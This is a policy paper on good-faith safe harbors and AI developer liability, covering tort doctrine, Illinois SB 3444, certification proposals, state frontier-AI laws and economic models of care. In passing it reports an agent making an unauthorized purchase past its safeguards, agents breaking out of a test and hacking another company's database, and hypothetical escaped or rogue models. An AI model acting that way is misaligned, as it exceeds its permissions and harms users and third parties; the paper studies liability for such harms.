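# Good-faith safe harbors in AI developer liability and their effect on deterrence

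## How liability deters and what a good-faith safe harbor changes

A good-faith safe harbor is a legal rule that frees a company from paying for harm if it followed certain safety rules or reasonably believed that it had. Some American states give businesses similar protection against lawsuits over data breaches. Policy writers have proposed a safe harbor for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and an immunity bill in Illinois has put the idea before legislators. The dispute is mostly about deterrence, meaning how the prospect of a penalty or payment affects how carefully someone acts. Supporters hope that protection will encourage developers to do more testing and disclosure, while doubters fear that developers will complete the paperwork and then take less care. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government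 agency, left the question of AI safe harbors open in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). One group that wrote to the agency warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape liability.

In February 2025, Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account but had never authorized it to buy anything. OpenAI had put safeguards in place to stop Operator from taking irreversible steps, including purchases, without express permission, but they failed (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Haykel notes that the same failure might have allowed far larger losses. The incident raises the question of whether a developer should pay for a harm it had taken precautions to prevent.

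### What a plaintiff has to prove

American courts would decide whether an AI developer is liable through tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. Judges make most of this law, state by state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes it in Restatements, which courts often consult but need not follow.

The default rule is negligence, which imposes liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. *Minnesota Negligence Law and the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Steenson, 2011) explains what a plaintiff must prove under the current Restatement. The plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty of care and did not exercise reasonable care. The plaintiff must also show physical harm that would not have occurred otherwise and that came from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. According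 to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Fowler would have trouble establishing duty, because negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A jury might also find him partly at fault because of the login. Under comparative negligence, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes, courts assign each side a percentage of the responsibility and usually reduce the plaintiff's damages in proportion.

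Reasonable care roughly requires a developer to take a precaution when its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, writes this as B < PL, where B is the burden and PL is the expected harm prevented (the probability of a loss times its size). Suppose a filter costs $1 million and would remove a 1-in-100 chance of a $300 million loss. PL is then $3 million, so a developer that leaves the filter out is negligent. Leaving it out saves $1 million but adds $3 million in expected liability, so a developer that anticipates this installs the filter. Liability deters only to the extent that the developer expects victims to sue and win, and expects to have the money to pay them.

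Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts reserve the rule mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, and would treat frontier AI in much the same way. A plaintiff must show that the activity belongs in the category and that it caused the injury. In the example above, a developer that had installed the filter would still pay for harm from whatever got past it, and so would have a reason to look for further precautions before any court had named them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think that frontier development could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but note that courts are quite hesitant to add activities to the category.

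Product liability lies somewhere between the two. The plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Lawyers often call this liability strict, though van der Merwe and colleagues describe it more accurately as a mix of standards that varies by state. Geistfeld shows that the usual test for claims about a product's design or warnings is the same comparison of B with PL. Whether the doctrine covers AI models at all is unsettled, since no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan points out that even if courts decide it is a product, the doctrine will not cover harms that arise without a commercial sale or distribution, such as those from a model that a developer runs only internally.

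### What following the rules counts for

Under the ordinary American rule, complying with a regulation is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it. This rule left a nursing home in Nashville, Tennessee, open to lawsuits after a fire killed sixteen people there on September 25, 2003. The building had no sprinklers, but no federal, state or local regulation required them in that type of building, and state inspectors had found the home in full compliance with the fire code a few months earlier. Thirty-two victims sued anyway, arguing that a careful owner would have installed sprinklers, and the company eventually settled. *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules* (Ausness, Barfield and colleagues, 2008) presents the case as an injustice to the owner.

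A jury can find a defendant negligent even if the defendant complied with a safety statute. This rule goes back to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, an 1892 case about a railroad crossing. The railroad had taken the precautions required by statute, but the Supreme Court held that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what ordinary care would require at every crossing on every occasion. The American Law Institute later adopted the same position, that a jury may still find negligence "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". The rule is now in Section 16 of the Restatement (Third), and Ausness and colleagues judged a draft of that section substantially similar to the older text. Judges in New Mexico use the state's model instruction, *Ordinary care; evidence*, to tell jurors that compliance "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive".

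A few courts give compliance even less weight. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes *Sullivan v. Werner*, a 2023 decision in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court barred evidence of compliance from product liability trials. The case involved a strict liability claim about a product's design, and the lower courts had reasoned that compliance bears on the maker's care, which is irrelevant under strict liability. The decision leaves Pennsylvania in a minority of two states, and only three justices joined the principal opinion, as JD Supra's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two* notes.

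Violating a safety rule hurts a defendant's case much more than complying with one helps it. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a person is negligent if they violate, without excuse, a statute meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to. This doctrine is called negligence per se. The plaintiff does not have to argue about reasonable care and must prove only the violation and the harm it caused. Courts usually extend the doctrine to regulations, although in some places, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a violation is only evidence for the jury to weigh.

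Critics have long called it lopsided that violating a safety regulation proves negligence while complying with one does not prove reasonable care. Geistfeld answers with an example in which reasonable care covers two risks, but regulators considered only the first when they required a precaution. A company that skips the precaution fails the test of reasonable care on the first risk alone, and would fail it more clearly if both were counted. A company that adopts the precaution has addressed the first risk, but a court can still find that a further precaution was worth its cost once the second risk is counted. The regulation therefore sets only a minimum standard. On this account, compliance should be a complete defense only when regulators weighed every risk that the lawsuit raises and chose the best level of safety, and when nothing important has changed since. A new or cheaper safeguard,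 or a newly discovered danger, is enough to reopen the question.

Ausness and colleagues reply that modern regulations typically reflect the state of the art, that agencies know more than juries, and that the threat of crushing verdicts drives out useful businesses. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often regulators resolve the whole safety question. Geistfeld considers prescription drugs, which should be the strongest case for the compliance defense, and notes that in 2007 a Food and Drug Administration subcommittee reported "serious scientific deficiencies" at the agency. Frontier AI looks like an even harder case for the defense. The technology changes quickly, and Ramakrishnan calls its advance regulation "anemic". Many of the rules a developer follows come from its own safety framework, the document in which it explains how it tests for and limits severe risks. Complying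 with a standard the company wrote for itself is more like following industry custom than obeying a regulator, and custom too is only evidence of care.

Ordinary law makes some allowance for honest effort. Section 15 of the Restatement lists five excuses for violating a statute, and one applies when "the actor exercises reasonable care in attempting to comply". Another applies when a statute's requirements are presented to the public in a confusing way. The Institute's commentary, which Geistfeld quotes, would also excuse someone who makes "a reasonable guess" at the meaning of a vague law. These excuses protect a defendant less than a good-faith safe harbor would. They excuse only the violation, so the plaintiff can still argue that reasonable care required something the statute never mentioned, as the Nashville families did about sprinklers in a case that a true safe harbor would have ended.

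### How strong the protection is

Lawmakers who want compliance to count for more have several options, most of which are loosely called "safe harbors." The ordinary rule gives developers the least protection. It treats compliance as evidence of care, so a developer may show the jury its test results, but the jury may not be persuaded.

A rebuttable presumption is stronger because the court assumes a fact in the defendant's favor until the plaintiff disproves it. Colorado law, for instance, presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with federal or state safety rules, but a plaintiff with good evidence can still win.

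An affirmative defense is even stronger because it defeats the claim, though the defendant has to prove it. Utah followed Ohio in creating one for data breaches. Honigman's *Utah Becomes Second State to Adopt a Safe Harbor* explains that a company escapes certain tort claims if it demonstrates that it created, maintained and reasonably complied with a written cybersecurity program. Still, a presumption that is easy to obtain may be worth more to a company than a defense it can seldom prove.

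Full immunity is the strongest form of safe harbor. It bars the claim entirely, and if its conditions are easy to verify, a judge can dismiss the case before the expensive stages of a lawsuit. Early dismissal matters to defendants, who (like the nursing home) often settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of continuing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a full safe harbor as the ideal incentive for developers to join a private oversight scheme, but limits it to tort claims over users' misuse of a model. It also offers two milder versions. One would protect developers only below a threshold of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, and the other would replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims.

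### What the developer must have done

A safe harbor's effect on deterrence depends on both how strong its protection is and what a developer must show to get it. People often confuse three possible conditions: actual compliance, reasonable belief in compliance, and the absence of recklessness.

Suppose a developer's rules require it to test each model for help with cyberattacks before release. A software error skips half the tests, and the developer releases the model without noticing. If protection requires actual compliance, the developer has none, because half the tests did not run. If it requires a reasonable belief in compliance, the answer depends on whether a careful company would have caught the error. If it requires only that the developer was not reckless, the developer is protected even if a routine check would have exposed the error, because recklessness means consciously disregarding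 a serious risk and nobody at the company was aware of this one.

"Good faith" can mean either an honest belief that one is following the rules, however foolish (the subjective sense), or a belief that a reasonable person in the same position would also have held (the objective sense). Some statutes spell out the objective version. *Utah Code Ann. § 13-39-304* (2026) gives a defense to a person who "reasonably relied" on an official mechanism and "took reasonable measures to comply", even if the person did not actually comply.

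A safe harbor for reasonable belief still pushes developers to run the required tests properly, but removes most of the pressure to do more. If developers lose protection only for recklessness, they also have much less reason to run those tests properly, and they can benefit from ignorance, since a developer cannot consciously disregard a danger it never looked for. Ramakrishnan expects ordinary liability to have a similar effect, with the threat of lawsuits discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Utah's legislators seem to have recognized this problem in their data-breach law. A company can lose the law's defense if it had actual notice of the threat that led to the breach, but according to JD Supra's *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies*, a risk assessment meant to improve security does not count as notice. A company therefore doesn't forfeit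 its protection merely by looking for weaknesses.

For decades, American criminal courts have applied a related rule, the exclusionary rule, under which prosecutors generally cannot use evidence at trial if the police got it through an unconstitutional search. The main modern justification is deterrence: officers who expect to lose the evidence will take more care to search lawfully. Since *United States v. Leon* in 1984, a good-faith exception has let prosecutors use such evidence when the police reasonably believed the search was lawful, for example because a judge had approved a warrant that later proved invalid. This exception and a safe harbor for reasonable belief both depend on the prediction that penalizing a reasonable mistake prevents nothing, because the person already thought the conduct was proper. The opposite prediction is that the penalty prevents some mistakes by leading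 police departments to train officers better and developers to check their tests more carefully. The analogy between police and AI developers is imperfect, because an officer with a warrant has relied on a judge, who has no stake in the search, whereas a developer may be relying on rules it wrote itself for a product it wants to sell.

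## What AI laws and bills offer developers, from immunity to strict liability

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for frontier developers, but none of these laws gives developers immunity from ordinary injury suits. In the United States, proposals to grant that immunity, or to hold developers liable regardless of fault, exist only as bills and policy papers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, concludes that the most burdensome state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The proposals are still worth reading closely because a safe harbor's effect depends on details such as who writes the safety rules and what a developer must do wrong to lose protection.

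### Illinois SB 3444

The clearest offer of immunity is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February as SB 3444. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and published two safety documents. The bill covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

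A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person had done it. Ordinary law still covers all other harms. If hackers used a model to cause $2 billion in damage but directed it at each step, their victims could still sue the developer for negligence. So could the victims of an autonomous agent that stole $900 million.

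Because of the threshold, a developer whose model acts on its own and kills 99 people may have to compensate every family, but if the model kills 100, the developer may owe nothing. By contrast, the milder, capped version of the safe harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* exposes developers to liability only when the harm is very large.

The developer writes the required safety protocol itself. The protocol must summarize, among other things, how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses and how it limits the risks, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. For example, the developer must describe "whether and how" it will use third parties for testing, so it could state that it uses none. It may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. It must have followed the protocol before releasing the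 model, and at release it must publish a report that summarizes the test results and its response to any risks. The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after release, but a developer that failed to do this monitoring would keep its immunity, because the duty to follow the protocol covers only the period before release.

A negligent developer could meet all of these conditions. Suppose a developer's protocol calls for a written quiz on nerve agents, although a careful company would have known that a model can fail the quiz and still guide someone through the laboratory work. The model fails the quiz, and the developer publishes the result and releases the model. A user then makes a nerve agent with the model's help and kills 150 people. A jury could well find the testing negligent, but the families would still lose under SB 3444 because the developer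 followed its own protocol and was unaware of the danger.

Strictly speaking, SB 3444 is not a good-faith rule. A developer would lose its immunity if a software error skipped half the tests it had promised, even if it honestly and reasonably believed that all of them had run. The bill combines a demanding rule about following the protocol with a lenient one about fault, and a developer can make the protocol easy to follow by promising little. Reasonable belief matters in only one clause, which lets a developer skip the publication requirements if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated.

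The bill also accepts other commitments in place of these conditions. A developer with a broadly similar protocol qualifies if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. It also qualifies if it signs an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Because the EU clause requires only agreement, a developer that agreed to the requirements and then broke them could argue that it was still immune. The drafting is also loose because it treats such a developer as having complied with the whole subsection, including the part about intent and recklessness. A court would probably be unwilling to protect a reckless developer on that basis.

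Illinois would have received little in return, because a safe harbor improves safety only if it gets developers to do something they would not have done anyway. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by mid-2026, so the leading developers may already have met the federal clause's requirement. The bill also accepts compliance with another state's substantially similar safety law, and California already required its largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

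*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing the bill. A company spokesperson argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's reach, because ordinary law would still cover smaller disasters. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

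Two law professors who spoke to Munis criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that state of mind typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. That describes strict liability, but it is far from certain that courts would treat frontier AI as a highly dangerous activity. Negligence is the more realistic comparison, and SB 3444 would be much easier on developers than that standard too. Gabriel Weil, the advocate of strict liability for frontier AI, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would only have to meet a very weak requirement to get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events.

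The bill stalled without a vote. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on May 22, 2026, sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### Immunity for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes a more demanding bargain. A government commission would license private bodies, rather than the developers themselves, to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would undergo a yearly audit, and in return nobody could sue it in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

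The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. A company can be grossly negligent without being aware of the danger, so this protection is easier to lose than the one in SB 3444, although ordinary carelessness would not end it. The certifying body could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people online.

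Ball's main argument compares AI with other technologies that the rest of the economy depends on. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would think of suing a power company because a customer misused electricity. Ball imagines a world of near-apes where someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything the drinkers went on to do, the seller would soon go out of business. Ball argues that AI developers would be in a similar position because liability depends on which harms were foreseeable, and almost any human misdeed is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

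The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because Ball says only the developer could take primary responsibility for some useful safeguards. These include monitoring for illicit requests and making models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Removing the developer's liability removes a major reason to take these precautions, so the certifier has to supply another. Ball largely accepts this, and points out that many of the industries with such protection from liability are also among the most heavily regulated. The proposal therefore depends on how well private certifiers and auditors do their work.

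Ball also has practical complaints about tort law. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived, and one bad ruling could set American companies back months in their competition with China. Only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, while the federal vaccine injury program delivers an estimated 85 percent. That comparison supports a compensation fund more than a safe harbor, which by itself pays victims nothing.

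Developers might shop for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would immediately end protection for every developer the certifier had approved. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier even if their own conduct was good. But the commission might be reluctant to revoke a license because doing so would expose blameless companies to lawsuits. A certifier that risks only its future fees may also tolerate more danger than one that has put up its own money, which would be a reason to require a bond. Ball expects certifiers to hire some experts from the AI industry, and suggests divestment rules and a cap on the share of staff with industry experience.

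Ball presents the scheme as a kind of market test because developers could choose between certification and ordinary liability. The people a model might injure would have no such choice, so heavy enrollment would show that developers preferred certification but would be little evidence that it made anyone safer.

The RISE Act, a narrower bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would give qualifying developers immunity from claims over errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product in professional work. It would override state law on those claims, with exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and use outside professional work. A patient harmed by a faulty AI diagnosis would then have to seek compensation from the doctor.

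### Good faith in the enacted state laws

The enacted state laws give good faith a much smaller role. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and may not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. The law exempts statements made in good faith only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances".

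The exception covers a developer's statements but not its conduct. If a software error caused a large developer to skip half the tests in its framework, and the company announced that it had run them all, the exception might excuse the announcement. It would not excuse the skipped tests, because failing to follow the framework is a separate violation with no good-faith exception. The state attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company of that size. As with SB 3444, a developer can lower its risk of a violation by writing a framework that promises less.

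California legislators added the exception when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it alongside larger concessions, including removing mandatory independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There is also a reasonable case for the exception on its merits, since a company that feared a penalty for every honest mistake would say as little about risk as it could.

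New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar good-faith exceptions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, about six weeks after SB 3444 stalled. Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York and Illinois, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

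Both laws also expressly bar private citizens from suing under them, so only the attorney general can enforce their requirements. This bar does not give developers immunity from other claims. If an Illinois developer ignores its published framework and its model injures someone, the victim cannot sue for the breach of SB 315 but can still sue for negligence and argue that a careful company would have followed the framework. Under SB 3444, the negligence suit itself would fail if the harm was large enough and the developer had met the conditions. California's law does not expressly bar private suits, though only the attorney general can collect its penalties. It also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

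A victim might even argue that the violation is negligence per se. That would be easier if the developer skipped a safety test than if it failed to publish a web page, because a missing page seldom causes an injury. Some courts might also read an express ban on private suits as a sign that legislators did not want the statute used in private cases at all.

Lawyers also use "safe harbor" for a feature of these laws that lets a developer satisfy some of the state requirements by meeting a federal standard the state has approved as equivalent. This feature has nothing to do with injured people. In California and New York it covers only incident reporting, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Illinois's version is broader but accepts a federal standard only if it also matches the state's rules on risk assessment and audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates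 the state law.

### Proposals to make developers pay

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is close to the reverse of SB 3444. It is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model kills 100 people, substantially injures 500, does more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. These thresholds are close to those in SB 3444, which would remove liability for negligence in many of the same disasters. The model bill also adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months, so a series of smaller accidents could trigger it.

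By adopting the bill, legislators would declare frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity, which courts have hesitated to do for new activities. A developer could not then escape liability by showing that it had published a protocol, received a clean audit or reasonably believed the model was safe, or by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Businesses that only use or build on a model would be exempt from this strict liability, and developers could not pass the cost on to them by contract.

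The model bill would be hardest on developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. They would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions, which they can't monitor or recall. The bill would deliberately make these developers strictly liable. Ball argues that any liability regime would do so in practice, because a developer can always protect a closed model better than an open one.

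For smaller harms, a second model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, takes a middle position. It would classify frontier models as products, but plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect. Courts would consider the developer's testing and safety protocols, and whether a person could realistically have stepped in to prevent the harm. Following regulations or industry standards would not by itself defeat a claim. The bill also aims to keep developers from benefiting from ignorance. They would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw an unfavorable conclusion from any records they failed to produce.

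Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed a federal version of this idea in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. The announcement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), compares them to a defective toy car that injures a child. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the grounds for suing a developer under the bill.

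The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect but not fault. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the law required the defective feature, but meeting safety standards is not enough. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That test concerns what anyone could have known, so a developer's honest ignorance would not satisfy it.

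| Law or proposal | Who gets protection | From what | On what conditions | How protection is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Frontier developers | Liability for specified harms of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a self-written protocol and publish a report, or accept EU or federal substitutes | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, or departing from the protocol before release |
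| Ball's certification proposal | Developers that a licensed private body has certified | Tort claims over misuse by others | Meet the certifier's standards and undergo yearly audits | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, decertification, or the certifier's loss of its license |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State penalties for false or misleading statements about risk, but not injury suits | Good faith; in California the statement must also have been reasonable | Dishonesty; in California, also an unreasonable belief |
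| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Liability for a defective product | Prove that the law compelled the defect or that nobody could have discovered it | Failure to prove either |
| Model product liability bill | No complete protection for compliance | Not applicable | Compliance does not by itself defeat a claim | Not applicable |
| Model strict-liability bill | Independent businesses and users, but not developers | The bill's strict liability for catastrophes | No shared management control with a responsible developer | Coming under such control |

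### Washington in the fall of 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care for AI companies. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A Chinese account of the same story, 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), names John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as the senators involved. It adds that the secretary could send government examiners to test products, and that Reuters could not immediately determine what would count as reasonable. President Trump suggested that existing powers were sufficient, so he was unlikely to sign such a law.

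*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. The senators were still divided over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

Unlike a tort plaintiff, the commerce secretary can demand evidence from a developer before anything goes wrong, but a duty to satisfy the secretary does not compensate people the model later injures. An earlier discussion draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, came closer to tort law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as imposing both liability and a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

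Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the administration would not give AI companies a "liability shield", which he said they had requested while warning of a possible catastrophe (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). "They can slow down any time they want to," he said. Pringle describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as asking for government help in coordinating and enforcing safety standards, which is different from asking for immunity. Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which the company's agents broke out of a test and hacked into the database of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ball's safe harbor would not have covered that incident, because the agents were under OpenAI's control and no customer had misused them.

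By October the White House was presenting lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that act outside anyone's instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected the policy to cause disputes over who would pay. If officials rely on liability in place of regulation, a broad safe harbor would remove much of the pressure they are counting on. It would also be hard to design, because developers would have few government rules to comply with.

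Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap that the experts described. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described it as an effort to clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and to make it easier for third parties to sue. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, went further with a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

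Supporters of the Hawley–Murphy approach argued explicitly from deterrence. At a hearing on September 30, senators said liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party.

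Federal law could also reduce developers' liability without using the word "immunity". Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the bill's override of state law after seven weeks of consultation. The wording of such a clause matters because negligence is itself state law. A clause that overrode only AI-specific statutes would displace SB 53 but still allow injury suits. If the clause covered every state-law claim over an AI model and Congress created no federal right to sue as a replacement, victims could recover nothing. Developers would then have more protection than SB 3444 offered, and that protection wouldn't depend on publishing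 a protocol.

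## Economic models of care, solvency and testing

Economists predict how a legal rule affects care by assuming that a possible injurer minimizes its own costs, then working out how much it would spend on precautions. Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, derived many of the standard results decades ago for accidents such as car crashes and chemical spills. The examples below apply these results to AI developers, but every dollar amount and probability in them is made up because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate real ones. The examples help identify which facts determine whether a safe harbor makes accidents more or less likely.

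### Spending under ordinary liability

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause one accident costing $100 billion. If the developer spends x billion dollars on safety, the probability of the accident is p(x) = 0.05·e^(−x/0.5). With no spending the risk is 5 percent, and each additional $500 million removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The developer minimizes x + p(x)·L, where L is the amount victims could collect from it after an accident. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) uses the same formula for injurers who can pay for all the harm they cause.

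Under strict liability, a developer that can pay in full has L = 100. Each additional dollar it spends reduces its expected payment by p(x)·L/0.5 dollars, so it keeps spending until that saving falls to one dollar. This happens when p(x)·L = 0.5, which for L = 100 means a risk of 0.5 percent. Solving 0.05·e^(−x/0.5) = 0.005 gives x = 0.5·ln 10, or about 1.15. The developer spends $1.15 billion and expects to pay $0.5 billion in damages, for a total cost of $1.65 billion. Because it pays for all the harm, its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for society.

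Negligence leads to the same spending if courts set reasonable care at exactly $1.15 billion. A developer that spends this much owes nothing, while one that spends less has an expected total cost of at least $1.65 billion. But to set the standard correctly, courts would have to know how well each precaution works. Shavell points out that under strict liability they need only measure the loss.

A developer with only $20 billion in assets would lose everything whether the accident cost $20 billion or $100 billion, so L = 20. It stops spending when p(x)·20 = 0.5, at a risk of 2.5 percent, which gives x = 0.5·ln 2, or about $350 million. This leaves five times as much risk as the solvent developer does. With assets of $10 billion or less, the developer would spend nothing.

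Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and may also build a plant it should not build. The same problem would limit the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, because the larger the catastrophe, the less likely it is that the developer could pay for it.

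A negligence rule sometimes gets companies with limited assets to take more care than strict liability does, because taking the required care frees them from liability instead of only making it less likely. A developer with $40 billion in assets would spend $0.69 billion on care under strict liability, for a total expected cost of $1.19 billion. Under negligence, it would spend the required $1.15 billion and owe nothing. The developer with $20 billion would still ignore the standard, because its total cost without complying is only $0.85 billion.

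Shavell derived this advantage by assuming that care takes effort but no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking reverses if care costs money, as AI safety work does. The correction is too small to change the result in the example, because spending $1 billion on safety barely reduces what victims could collect from a company with $40 billion.

### What immunity changes

Suppose legislators offer full immunity to any developer that spends $0.8 billion on safety. The solvent developer and the one with $20 billion both accept, because they would otherwise expect to pay more in total ($1.65 billion and $0.85 billion, respectively). Neither has a reason to spend more than $0.8 billion, so the risk for each is p(0.8) = 0.05·e^(−1.6), or 1.0 percent.

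The safe harbor doubles the risk from the solvent developer's model, adding about half a percentage point, and cuts the risk from the poorer developer's model by more than half, removing about one and a half points. It therefore reduces expected accidents overall as long as there are fewer than about three solvent developers for every poorer one.

A lenient threshold makes both developers more dangerous. If spending $200 million is enough for immunity, both spend only that much and the risk is 3.4 percent. Qualifying under SB 3444, the stalled Illinois bill, could have cost even less.

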